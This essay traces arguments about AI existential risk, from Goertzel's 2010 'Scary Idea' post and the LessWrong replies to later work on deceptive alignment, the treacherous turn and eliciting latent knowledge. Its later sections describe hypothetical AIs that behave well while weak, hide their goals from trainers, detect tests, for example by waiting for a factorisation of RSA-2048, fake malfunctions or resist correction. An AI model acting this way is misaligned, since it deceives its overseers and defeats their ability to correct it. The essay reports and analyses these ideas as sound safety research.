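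It is harder to establish whether GPT-4 cared about morality. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, allowed that it might only predict human morality or even be lying about its motives, but thought it more plausible that its good behaviour had generalised. One commenter on his 2023 post asked what evidence there was that a model merely predicts human values and does not hold them. The later experiments on insecure code suggest that a model can know what people value and still act against it, since GPT-4o presumably kept that knowledge after the training that led it to give misaligned answers. Harmless examples largely reversed such a change, so it seems fairly easy to alter how a model uses its knowledge, in either direction.

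## The "Scary Idea" exchange of 2010

An AI could understand people and still pursue a goal that harms them, but that leaves open how likely such an AI is. Goertzel addressed this question on 29 October 2010 in his blog post "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)".

Goertzel had recently written about his work on OpenCog, and readers influenced by SIAI had filled the comments. Many hoped the project would fail, because they thought building an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was practically the same as killing everybody. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being 100% sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel doubted that this person had any direct connection with SIAI. But others sent him similar messages privately, and several people asked him to explain where he stood.

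In the version published by IEET, Goertzel defined the Scary Idea as the claim that progress towards advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI", or something close to it, is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He agreed that AGI was risky and could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity, but he disputed that this was "highly likely".

Goertzel said that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had never found a clear argument for the claim. He therefore put one together himself, from four premises:

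1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with only roughly human values would probably soon lose its respect for them.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from a design without a proof of Friendliness will very probably produce a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

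Readers discussed the post at length on LessWrong. One said the reconstruction matched what people on the site had been saying all along, and found it odd that Goertzel had needed to write it. Others asked for a link to a single document that set out the whole argument. The closest anyone could offer was Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter on global risk, but a reader who went through its 44 pages found nothing much like what Goertzel had asked for.

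Three days after the post, a LessWrong member called XiXiDu made a similar complaint about SIAI's probabilities. In *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, XiXiDu (2010) wrote that nobody could reassess the estimates without the variables and formulas behind them. XiXiDu also quoted Michael Anissimov, SIAI's media director, who had told a mailing list that July to "stop taking the numbers so damn seriously" and think in terms of subjective probability distributions. His advice is reasonable as a warning against false precision, but other people still need to be able to examine the reasons behind a subjective distribution.

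### Minds picked at random

Goertzel found the premise about random minds "reasonably plausible". He thought a mind with enough real-world intelligence might tend to feel connected to the universe and so be reluctant to crush other beings, but he was no more certain of this than of the opposite.

One LessWrong commenter went much further and argued that intelligence beyond a certain point requires empathy. The commenter reasoned that an AGI that wiped out humanity would give up an endless series of profitable exchanges for a small immediate gain. Another commenter appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that both parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, because her time is worth more in surgery.

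Vladimir Nesov answered that comparative advantage can make trading with people better than ignoring them, but a powerful AI could instead use their land, energy and atoms for something else. Suppose ignoring people is worth 0 to the AI, trading with them is worth 5, and turning everything they use into more computers is worth 500. The AI will choose the computers. This seems to me a decisive reply to the argument from trade, provided the AI doesn't already care about people and is strong enough to take what they have.

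The premise has a different weakness, which is that nobody builds an AGI by picking a mind at random. This point is behind Goertzel's phrase "mind children". When Goertzel later interviewed Anissimov, Anissimov asked, "Would you rather your AI be based on Hitler or Gandhi?" Even human minds, a tiny part of all possible minds, differ enough for the choice to matter a great deal. But Hitler and Gandhi were both human, so the example doesn't show how far outside the human range a designer is likely to land.

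Goertzel sharpened his objection in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), when Muehlhauser asked which parts of Bostrom's paper "The Superintelligent Will" failed to persuade him. The paper's "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel said that this might be true, but asked who cared about possibility "in principle". He instead proposed an "interdependency thesis", which holds that in practice a system's level of intelligence and its goals depend heavily on each other.

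Bostrom's thesis is a good answer to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI must be kind. Goertzel was right that it doesn't show that an unkind one is likely. But his own thesis leaves much the same gap, because goals could depend heavily on intelligence even if greater intelligence didn't tend to produce goals that people would like.

### Two meanings of "fragile"

Goertzel doubted that human value was particularly fragile. It had changed a great deal over time and took many forms, and he expected it to keep changing alongside AGI and other technology.

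A reader on LessWrong replied that Goertzel had misdescribed the worry. The reader said the main problem was the difficulty of giving an AGI even roughly human values, which most AGI programmers underestimated. Yudkowsky had followed up his example of the 245 components in a 2009 essay, "Value Is Fragile", where the missing component was boredom. He argued that an AI without boredom might find the best possible experience and fill the future with copies of it.

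Goertzel and Yudkowsky therefore meant different things by "fragile." Goertzel's evidence came from people, who can revise one value in light of all their others. Yudkowsky was writing about a copy of human values with a part missing. Similarly, English has changed greatly since Chaucer and still works, but a translation program that had never learned the word "not" would be dangerous from the start.

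That reply defeats Goertzel's argument from history but doesn't establish the premise. Yudkowsky claimed only that more than one omission would ruin the future, not that every omission would. An AI that lacked boredom but cared about people's wishes would presumably stop when they complained. Whether roughly human values are good enough depends on which parts designers are likely to miss, and neither side had a way to estimate that.

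Another commenter acknowledged that values had changed since Victorian times, but argued that this took generations, while an AGI with access to a microchip factory might transform the world in weeks. The commenter compared human values to a mountain, which withstands the weather but would not withstand falling into the sun. The strength of this argument depends on the case for a hard takeoff.

### How fast an AGI could take off

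Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but didn't think he had a good way to estimate its probability. He considered one very unlikely until an AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very bright human. He expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual, so he thought people would see a hard takeoff coming.

A commenter answered that nuclear fission also had a gradual history. Physicists worked towards it for years, but the reaction itself was over almost at once, and understanding the bomb well would not have saved anyone in Hiroshima. This shows that a slow approach can end in a sudden event. It is less effective against Goertzel's point about warning, since the physicists had years to decide whether to build the bomb.

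Another reader described a possible takeoff in which somebody copies Yudkowsky's brain into software, runs a million copies at 1,000 times his normal speed, and has them improve their own code by trial and error. In a week, each copy would live through about 19 years, and together they would do about 19 million years of work. A critic called the scenario "laughably overoptimistic", partly because it depended on a copied brain needing little computing power. Running all the copies would take a billion times the computing power of one copy at normal speed. The critic also expected software improvements to bring large gains early and smaller ones later, unless the AI could also expand its hardware.

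The economist Robin Hanson was sceptical for other reasons. In *Goertzel on Friendly AI* (2010), he doubted that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. Even if one could, he saw only a remote chance that a provably friendly design would hold it back, and an even smaller chance that a small, secretive team would produce that design.

Hanson had opened his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky by describing an imaginary company called UberTool, in a story that he and colleagues reprinted. UberTool claims that its tools improve one another so effectively that it will soon outgrow the rest of the economy. Hanson thought investors would be right to doubt this, because tools normally improve through the work of many firms that buy from and copy one another. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could redesign the part of itself that does the designing, whereas a company's tools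 do not redesign its engineers' brains.

By January 2012 Goertzel seemed closer to SIAI on this premise. Muehlhauser and Goertzel began by listing what they agreed on, including that humans are on a risky course in general. Goertzel then accepted that vastly superhuman AI had a good chance of following human-level AI. He also called it "almost obvious" that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value and that a controlled one could do enormous good. A reader asked why, given these views, he was puzzled that OpenCog alarmed people. Presumably he thought an AI built and taught as he intended would probably turn out well.

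Both sides can now cite measurements. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The same month, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic made these ratings with its own models, so they deserve some caution.

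On the other side, Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A strong feedback loop should make that rate climb. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

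A feedback loop could stay weak for a long time before becoming strong. Suppose research consists of equally long tasks done one after another, and AI does its share instantly.

| Share of tasks that AI does | How many times as fast research goes |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

Most of the acceleration comes when people have almost nothing left to do, and it might never come if the last few tasks are much harder to automate than the others. So far, progress has been gradual and public, much as Goertzel expected, but his prediction covered only the path to human-level intelligence, not the speed of progress after that.

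### What untested code shows

Goertzel had no strong sense of how likely a takeoff was to end well if the AGI's design seemed friendly but had not been proved so. He thought the odds depended on many features of the AGI, which researchers would identify over the coming years and decades by experimenting with early systems.

The most direct reply on LessWrong came from a commenter who drew on experience as a programmer. Complex software nearly always has bugs in its untested parts, because people are bad at predicting what a program will do in situations they haven't imagined. The commenter argued that a self-improving AGI is likely to have bugs in the part that stops it from killing everyone, because developers could not test the whole system without risking a takeoff.

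Sceptics in the thread found this absurd. They said that programmers test components separately, and that people clever enough to build an AGI could surely build an enclosure to test it in. One of them suggested a "controlled ascent" and pointed out that computers already detect and fix some bugs. The defenders answered that an AI with a mistake in its utility function would have no reason to correct it. That answer has some merit, but it assumes the AI would resist correction, and Yudkowsky had tried in 2001 to design an AI that wouldn't.

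The comparison with software suggests that the first AGI would very likely have faults, but not that they would likely be fatal. A faulty accounting program usually crashes or prints a wrong number, and a faulty AGI might also just stop working. The Scary Idea follows only if most faults in an AGI's goals would leave it highly capable and in conflict with people. Another defender did claim that the target was so small that anything short of a proof left almost no chance of a good outcome. Goertzel had asked somebody to argue for this claim, but the thread contains little argument for it.

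He also doubted that anyone could produce the proof. One commenter thought this made matters worse, because if an unproved AGI is likely to be fatal and a proof is impossible, nobody should build AGI at all.

### From "possible" to "highly likely"

Goertzel's main complaint was that showing something scary to be possible "is a very different thing from having an argument that it's likely". Some illustrative numbers make the gap clearer. Suppose that somebody has built an advanced AGI without a proof of safety, and that disaster then requires three things:

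1. The AGI goes through a hard takeoff.
2. If it does, it ends up with goals that leave no room for people.
3. If it has such goals, nobody manages to stop it.

| Chance of each step, given the ones before it | Chance of all three |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 51% |
| 95% | 86% |

These figures are hypothetical and show only how confident a person would have to be in each step to accept the Scary Idea. Someone who finds every step quite likely, at 80%, should expect disaster about half the time, which most people would not call "highly likely". Calling it that would take something closer to 95% for every step, and Goertzel did not think anybody could be so sure about takeoffs. But even 12.5% is a one-in-eight chance of human extinction, so rejecting the Scary Idea as he worded it falls far short of showing that AGI is safe.

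The calculation also leaves out every other way disaster could happen. If an AGI that does not take off still has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, perhaps because people misuse it, the middle figure rises from 51% to 56%. A sceptic can also lower the total by dividing the same story into more steps, since ten steps at 95% each come to only 60%. Yudkowsky later called this the "multiple-stage fallacy". People who commit it tend to forget that each probability should assume all the earlier steps have happened.

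Uncertainty about a few steps in an argument leaves a wide range of probabilities for its conclusion. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen multiplied the probabilities of human-level machines, of their rapid self-improvement, and of the transformation of the world that might follow. He thought a reasonable person could choose any value from 0.1 to 0.9 for each of the first two and from 0.2 to 0.9 for the third, which gives a product between 0.2% and 73%. Nielsen was estimating the chance of a singularity, not of extinction, but the steps in Goertzel's reconstruction are at least as uncertain.

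Some of the apparent disagreement came from people estimating different things. A LessWrong commenter noted that a poll at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks had put the existential risk from machine intelligence at 5%, and accused Yudkowsky of overconfidence because he had given a far higher figure in 2005. Someone else pointed out that the 5% was the combined chance that people would build AI and that it would be unfriendly, while Yudkowsky's figure assumed that Goertzel's company had already built it first. A person who thought AGI had a 10% chance of arriving within the poll's time frame, and a 50% chance of being fatal if it did, would also answer 5%.

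Goertzel mentioned that Hanson, Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil did not accept the Scary Idea either. A reader asked for a source on Bostrom, who had urged caution about AI. In 2015 Goertzel himself grouped Bostrom with Yudkowsky among the alarmists.

Several commenters thought that "likely" was the wrong test in any case, because the stakes were so high. One of them counted successful AI development as worth 1, the end of humanity as −1,000,000, and stopping to work on safety as 0. If development has a 1% chance of ending humanity, its expected value is

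0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) ≈ −9,999.

If there is only a 1% chance that this estimate of the danger is right, and otherwise no danger, the result is still about −99. Another commenter compared this to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. The comparison is a little unfair, since people routinely insure against events with a 1% chance of happening.

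A better objection is that the calculation leaves out the harm done by stopping. Goertzel thought that advanced AGI could cure diseases and help people survive other dangerous technologies, and he answered the comment about the Holocaust by saying that anyone who avoided building it was "killing my grandma". Somebody in the thread pointed out that about 150,000 people die every day. Even that is small beside the loss of humanity, so these deaths alone would justify only a modest increase in risk. The possibility that delay would make extinction more likely is a much bigger problem for the calculation.

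### Build the toddlers first

Goertzel did not propose to carry on regardless. His plan in the post at IEET had four stages:

1. Build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters, and robot maids and butlers.
2. Study their ethics as well as their thinking.
3. Develop a theory of AGI intelligence and ethics from experiments and conceptual work together.
4. Decide collectively what to do next, in the light of that theory.

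The decision might be to build an AI capable of a hard takeoff, to pause because of the risks, or to build an "AGI Nanny" that would watch over humanity and keep dangerous technologies under control. Goertzel thought most AI researchers already took a plan like this for granted. Goertzel and Pitt later presented their proposed measures as a middle way between "throttling" AGI development and pursuing it recklessly.

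Goertzel himself raised the obvious objection that, if the Scary Idea is right, one of the early systems might take off before anybody has a theory. He replied that he didn't believe the Scary Idea, but that was the point in dispute. His better answer was that he expected no takeoff before an AGI was plainly as intelligent as a very bright person. If so, an artificial toddler would be safe to study. It would still be hard to know when to stop, because the experiments become more informative as the systems get closer to being dangerous.

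One LessWrong reader suggested a compromise in which developers would let an AI propose improvements to itself but not install them. They would keep it in this "open loop" until they had a design proven to be Friendly, perhaps with the AI's help. The reader thought such a project would be safer than one that refused to build any AGI without a proof, because it could more easily stay a year or so ahead of reckless competitors. Someone replied that the developers would have to prevent the AI from exploiting a security hole to install the improvements itself.

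Other readers also worried about competition, and one thought a project could be too rigorous as well as too careless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team's AGI has a 20% chance of killing everyone if the team hurries and a 5% chance if it takes its time, while its careless rivals' AGI has a 50% chance.

| | Team hurries | Team takes its time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the team finishes first | 60% | 20% |
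| Risk from the team's own AGI | 0.6 × 20% = 12% | 0.2 × 5% = 1% |
| Risk from the rivals' AGI | 0.4 × 50% = 20% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| Total risk | 32% | 41% |

The team's caution makes its own AGI four times as safe but the world more dangerous. The world becomes safer if the rivals can be persuaded to slow down too, which was one reason for SIAI to publicise the danger. Goertzel thought people would never voluntarily halt technological progress.

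Goertzel was more worried about nasty people using early AGIs for massive destruction than about a takeoff. A commenter asked whether this was a different danger, since somebody was bound to be reckless. Another replied that governments can try to control who has nuclear bombs if the danger is that someone will use one, but that nobody must ever start a nuclear reaction if the danger is that any reaction will ignite the atmosphere. Goertzel's proposed programme makes sense for the first kind of danger, and SIAI's insistence on a proof makes sense for the second.

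Someone unsure which danger was greater could still decide what to work on. One reader argued that many people were already trying to make machines more intelligent, while practically nobody was trying to understand what goals to give them. Another reader thought this was a good reason to study goals but a poor reason to campaign against AI research. Goertzel could have accepted most of this without accepting the Scary Idea.

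### Goertzel's answer in 2025

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had also worked at MIRI for many years, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Goertzel replied with the essay in which he recalled Yudkowsky's visit to Webmind.

He kept his central argument from 2010. He still accepted that nobody could rule out human extinction, but thought Yudkowsky had gone from uncertainty to near-certain doom without adequate grounds. He also still rejected the picture of an AGI as a mind drawn at random, because people would build it for particular purposes.

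By 2025 Goertzel had become more confident about the link between intelligence and values. In 2010 he had only suggested that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. In 2025 he argued that a mind's values and intelligence develop together, so designers should not think of intelligence as a neutral tool that could serve any goal. He also put far more weight on who controls AGI. He wanted it to run on decentralised networks that no single company or government owns, and to develop by doing useful work in fields such as medicine and education.

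The book's claim differs from the one he had attacked in 2010. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. They made no exception for a provably Friendly design that somebody might soon complete, and called for an international halt. They argued that developers now grow AI systems by training instead of designing them piece by piece, and that training gives a system goals related only loosely and unpredictably to what its developers wanted. This argument, too, differs from the earlier one because it doesn't depend on a random draw.

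Goertzel's point that people will build AGI for human purposes is a weaker answer to the book than it was to the premise about random minds, because Yudkowsky and Soares agree that developers have purposes but doubt that training transmits them. Goertzel's claim that values and intelligence develop together does address their argument, but he would also have to show that the resulting values would be acceptable to people.

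It is also unclear whether the book's claim covers Hyperon, Goertzel's successor to OpenCog. Hyperon combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary search, so Goertzel could say that it is not much like current techniques. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that he still relies on the present understanding of AI.

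## How learned values came to be seen as unverifiable

If current methods produce goals that are hard for researchers "to predict or shape", as *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, puts it, developers need some way of finding out, after training, which values a system has ended up with. Between 2003 and 2019 Yudkowsky and several others built up an argument that they have none. It has four premises:

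1. Training and testing show developers how a system behaves, not what it values.
2. Any finite record of behaviour fits many different sets of values.
3. A weak system may behave well because it cannot yet do otherwise, or cannot yet get away with it.
4. The inner workings of a learned system do not show which values it has.

If all four are true, developers could approve a system whose values they would hate, and learn of their mistake only when it was powerful enough to act on those values.

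### "A nice, invisible, silent kill"

The third premise goes back to May 2003, when Yudkowsky warned that Hibbard's design would "appear to work" until the AI was strong enough to replace people. He called this "a nice, invisible, silent kill". He was explaining why the makers would not notice in time that they had chosen the wrong reward. Yudkowsky had found that mistake by reading Hibbard's description.

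His remark gives two different reasons why an AI might behave well. It may lack the means to make mannequins, as a dog may leave food on a high shelf alone because it can't reach it. Its makers could expose that AI by giving it the means, or a convincing imitation of them. But an AI that holds back because it expects to lose has a reason to behave well in the tests its makers design to catch it. Yudkowsky mentioned both in one sentence and did not explore the difference.

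SIAI did at least want to examine the AI's internal reasoning. In a message that another list member quoted on 14 May 2003, Hibbard objected that the institute's guidelines involved "digging into the AI's reflective thought process" to control what it thought. He wanted people to look after the AI's values and its teachers, and otherwise to ensure only that it learned and reasoned accurately. This made some sense for his 2001 design, in which engineers installed a fixed recogniser of happiness that they could study separately, but less for his 2004 design, in which the recogniser kept learning. To find out what that machine classified as happiness after ten years, people would have had to examine what it had learned.

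Yudkowsky's complaint changed in June 2006. His 15 labelled pictures of smiles, dogs and boats fitted more than one rule, so he could no longer say which rule an AI would learn from them. On 12 June he wrote that the danger arises "if you do not understand *how* the AI is classifying" its examples and the AI then enters a drastically different context. In his chapter draft of 31 August 2006, he called this kind of failure especially dangerous because the system appears to work until its context changes.

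Developers who understood their AI could try to correct it. If they saw that it was responding to the shape of a smile, they could add pictures of smileys labelled "no" and check again. So by 2006 Yudkowsky had moved from arguing that developers would train the wrong thing to arguing, roughly, that developers who did not understand their own system could not tell what they had trained. He had not yet argued that they could not gain that understanding.

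### Looking inside

Others had made that argument about neural networks long before. MIRI's survey *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* quotes Whitby, who wrote in 1996 that people can test a neural network on many cases and know that it works, but will typically never know exactly how. A network stores what it has learned as a large collection of numbers, mostly the strengths of its connections, and an engineer who reads those numbers learns very little about why the network produced a particular answer.

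*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) brought this problem into the dispute about AGI. Its first example is a bank that uses a learning program to judge mortgage applications. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that the program never sees an applicant's race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling. Given ten applications that human judges consider equally good, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

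It may be nearly impossible to find out why a complicated neural network made a decision, but an auditor can follow the branches of a decision tree and may discover, for example, that it penalises people who were born or used to live in poor districts. Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded that AI programs should be "transparent to inspection" as well as powerful.

The outward test revealed the discrimination without anybody opening the program, but only because the people running it knew what to look for and could make up ten comparable applications. "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" gives a second argument for why such a test would not be enough for an AGI. The designer of a toaster can imagine bread going in and check what happens to it. Deep Blue's programmers could not list its moves in advance. If they could have, it would have played no better than they did. They were confident only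 that its moves would tend to lead to a win.

An AGI would work in thousands of situations that no one had foreseen. Its makers could not check its behaviour in every situation, so they would have to check what it was trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky admitted that this puts an engineer in an awkward position. They compared it to promising that an aeroplane is very safe without knowing whether it will fly by flapping its wings or by filling itself with helium.

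Deep Blue's programmers knew that it was trying to win because they had written the part that aimed at winning. A trained network's aims are harder to verify because nobody writes that part. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had thus made safety depend on inspecting a system's aims while describing the most complicated learning systems as nearly impossible to inspect. Their finished chapter appeared online in July 2014.

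In its survey, MIRI was more cautious about which methods are transparent, because it saw opacity as partly a matter of a system's size and the tools available. Researchers usually regard a Bayesian network, a diagram of events and the probabilities connecting them, as easier to read than a neural network, but MIRI pointed out that this isn't true of one with hundreds of nodes that match no concept people use. A logical system may be easy to follow with 200 rules, but perhaps not with 100,000. Some researchers had also extracted readable rules from neural networks, though their methods were still primitive.

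### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known version of the idea that an AI might behave well as a strategy. The excerpt published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* describes a future in which driverless lorries sometimes crash and military drones sometimes hit civilians. These accidents become rarer as the software becomes more intelligent, and people reasonably infer that smarter machines are safer. A research group then tests a general AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it can't affect the world. The AI cooperates, and it does so more reliably as the researchers increase its intelligence. When they let it out, it turns on them.

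Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the case in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and then, once it is strong enough, starts without warning to remake the world according to its own values. He wrote that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". In his scenario, the safety record that reassured everybody was accurate, but it came from systems that had nothing to gain by waiting.

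An AI can make a treacherous turn without having planned from the start to deceive anyone. Suppose its goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For years, the only way it knows to do this is by being useful and pleasant and earning money, and it gets better at all of these as it grows more capable. Eventually it works out that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. Nobody could have caught the AI lying before then, because it had no bad intention to hide. If it is still too weak to carry out the new plan, it may start to conceal it.

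Bostrom also warned against assuming that a deceptive AI would always try to survive. It might expect its programmers to replace it with a new design that has much the same goal. It could then deliberately malfunction in a way that made the engineers who examined the failure think they had learned something and trust the next system more. This possibility makes the hypothesis hard to test. If good behaviour and a convincing breakdown are both compatible with treachery, neither is evidence against it. Bostrom also gives no estimate of how often treachery would occur.

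In *The Value Learning Problem*, which MIRI announced on 29 January 2015 in *New report*, Soares argued that "testing alone is not enough" for value learning, and gave two reasons. First, if developers leave some important part of human values out of the training examples, they will probably leave it out of the tests too, since the same people write both. Second, a system that knows its operators are watching and would disapprove of its preferences "may well pass all tests", because it can leave the laboratory only by passing.

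The first of these is an ordinary engineering problem, and outsiders who write their own tests can reduce it. The second affects what a test result is worth. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a system is hiding a goal they would reject. Suppose also that a system with nothing to hide passes every test, and that one with a hidden goal gives itself away in each test with probability *s*, independently of the others. After *n* clean tests, the chance that the system is hiding something is

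0.2 × (1 − *s*)ⁿ / [0.2 × (1 − *s*)ⁿ + 0.8].

| Chance of giving itself away in one test | Chance of a hidden goal after 20 clean tests | After 200 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 10% | 3% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 17% | 3% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |

Developers learn nothing from testing a system that never slips, however many tests they run, but a few hundred tests are quite informative if the slip rate, *s*, is even 1%. Most of the disagreement about testing is therefore about the value of *s*, which would presumably fall as systems became more capable.

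### A correct reward and a different goal

Until then, the argument had been about systems whose makers had chosen a poor reward or poor examples. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued that the problem would remain even if the reward were perfect. MIRI supported the research.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) describes training as a search through a network's possible settings for ones that score well on some measure, called the base objective. The search might find a network that itself searches through possible plans and chooses those that rank highest on a measure of its own. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and its measure the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good scores in training.

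Hubinger and colleagues used evolution as an analogy. It selected people for passing on their genes but gave them brains that pursue other things, so some people decide to have no children. They offered this as an illustration and did not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

They therefore separated two problems. Outer alignment means making the base objective match what the programmers want, and inner alignment means making the learned goal match the base objective. For example, inner alignment fails if an agent is rewarded for reaching doors that are always red in training and learns to seek red things instead. The CoinRun agent later failed in a similar way when it learned to run past the coin.

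A more capable system might also understand the training process. Hubinger and colleagues used the term deceptive alignment for a system that follows the base objective only so that training won't change its own goal. They illustrated it with a robot on a small grid whose goal is to reach corner B as often as possible, while its trainers want it to go to corner A. The robot will run five times, and the trainers can change it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on either of those runs, they will alter it to go to A from then on, and it will have reached B once. If it goes to A both times, they will leave it unchanged, and it can go to B on the remaining three runs.

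The robot knows all this, so it does what its trainers want for exactly as long as they can change it. It could gain something from deception even if it couldn't tell which run it was in. If it goes to B every time, it gets there only once before its trainers intervene. If it tosses a coin before each run and goes to B on heads, it gets there 1.125 times on average. But its trainers would then see it misbehave fairly often, so this kind of deception is much easier to catch.

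Hubinger and colleagues thought deceptive alignment required three things:

- The system's goal extends beyond the current round of training. Otherwise it has no reason to protect the goal from later changes.
- It has some idea that training is selecting it for a purpose, and of what the purpose is.
- It expects the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because it can do something to stop it.

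These requirements are substantial, and the agent in CoinRun presumably met none of them. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure what would lead a system to acquire a goal that extends across rounds of training, though they suspected that some tasks would encourage one. They thought a capable system could fairly easily learn about its own training. An AI that forecasts technology shares, for example, might need to read about current AI.

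Hubinger and colleagues expected training to do little to correct a system that met all three conditions. Training changes a network when its score falls short. A system that has learned what its trainers want, and does it, scores well even if its real goal is different, so that goal stays more or less fixed. However, a deceptive system has to spend some of its computation checking for a chance to defect. If developers penalised wasted computation, training might favour a system that simply had the right goal. Nobody knew how much computation this checking would take, and Hubinger and colleagues called their analysis speculative.

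They also considered whether developers could remove every difference between training and use, so that the system never knew when it was safe to defect. But a simulated world differs from the real one, and a system in use may run for longer or have more memories. The system might even wait to defect until it received news that somebody had factorised RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. Its trainers could not fake that news, because nobody can yet factorise the number, so the system could rule out a test just by checking for this one event.

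The idea that an AI might recognise when it was being tested was a side issue in 2003, when Yudkowsky mentioned an AI that calculates whether it can win. By 2019 it was central to a stronger claim, that developers might choose the right reward, see perfect behaviour, and still have trained a system with some other goal that it had good reason to conceal.

### Unverified or unverifiable

A system's values are unverified if nobody has established what they are, and unverifiable if nobody could. The texts from 2003 to 2019 support "unverified" well, but "unverifiable" fits only a system that conceals its goal perfectly and that people can study only from the outside. Better tools and a good definition could remove the obstacles that Hubinger and colleagues described. They wrote that methods for selecting a network by its inner workings were out of reach primarily because of the "limitations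 of current transparency methods", and that formal verification was difficult because nobody had a formal definition of what it means for a network to optimise something.

Behaviour fits many sets of values, but that does not rule out learning values from it if the system can ask about unclear cases. The first of eight research topics in Taylor and colleagues (2016) was how to build systems that detect when their training examples leave a new case undecided and tell someone. They aimed for a strong guarantee that a system would make "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period, and they pointed to an existing framework called KWIK ("knows what it knows").

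In a simple version, the system keeps every rule that fits its examples so far. When it meets a new case, it answers only if all the remaining rules give the same answer, and otherwise it asks a person. Each question eliminates at least one rule. If it starts with eight rules and one of them is right, it will ask at most seven questions and never give a wrong answer. With Yudkowsky's rules about smiling people and smile shapes, it would answer correctly about the dogs and boats and ask about the first smiley, and the answer to that one question would leave only the right rule.

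The method depends on starting with a short list that includes the right rule. With no restriction on the rules, the system has to ask about everything. Soares worried about a case in between, in which the system spends a week asking its programmers about wind patterns and another week asking about differences in altitude. By the time it asks whether happy-looking people need to have brains, the programmers have lost interest. They think this question matters far more than the wind, but the system can't know that unless it already understands them fairly well.

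Trainers could also search for revealing cases, which Hubinger and colleagues discussed as adversarial training. For each goal simpler than the right one, the trainers would need a situation in which it leads to different behaviour from the right goal. If simplicity is measured by length in bits, about a thousand goals are shorter than one of 10 bits, about a million are shorter than one of 20 bits, and about a trillion are shorter than one of 40 bits. One situation may rule out many goals at once, so the number of tests need not grow as fast as the number of goals. But human values would take far more than 40 bits to write down, and Hubinger and colleagues thought that training a system this way to have a very complicated goal would be very difficult, "though not impossible".

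People's judgements can also mislead a system when those people are misinformed about what it did. Soares gave the example of an operator whose friend has to go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend the savings on improving the operator's life. If it reports in both cases that the friend is safe, the operator will prefer the second outcome. A system that learned from this approval would learn that the friend hardly matters.

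Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, proposed handling such cases by modelling what the evaluator believes the AI did. In Soares's example, a system that knew its operator believed the friend was safe could interpret the approval correctly. Lang and Forré worked out how much ambiguity about human values remains under this approach and when it disappears. This directly answers the claim that feedback can never establish what people value, but it does not show whether a system that has inferred people's values has adopted them.

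Verifying learned values requires finding out what is going on inside the system. Encouragingly, OpenAI's researchers traced the misbehaviour of models trained on bad examples to a "toxic persona", something inside a large network that was related to its character. Bostrom and Yudkowsky might not have expected such a finding in 2011. But those models were already misbehaving openly, so the researchers knew there was something to find, whereas a developer with a well-behaved model does not know whether to keep looking.

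The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied a closely related problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which describes an AI that predicts what a camera will show. Somebody may tamper with the camera so that the predicted picture looks fine even though something terrible has happened. The AI "knows" about the tampering, in the sense that its predictions depend on it, but the picture does not show it. ARC asked how to train the AI to report what it knows.

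The obvious way to train an AI to tell developers about itself is to ask it questions to which people know the answers and reward correct replies. But the AI might learn to report either what is true or what a person watching the camera would believe, and both would earn the same reward. The two differ only when the person is mistaken, and people can't write down correct answers for cases in which they are mistaken. This is the same problem Yudkowsky raised with the smileys.

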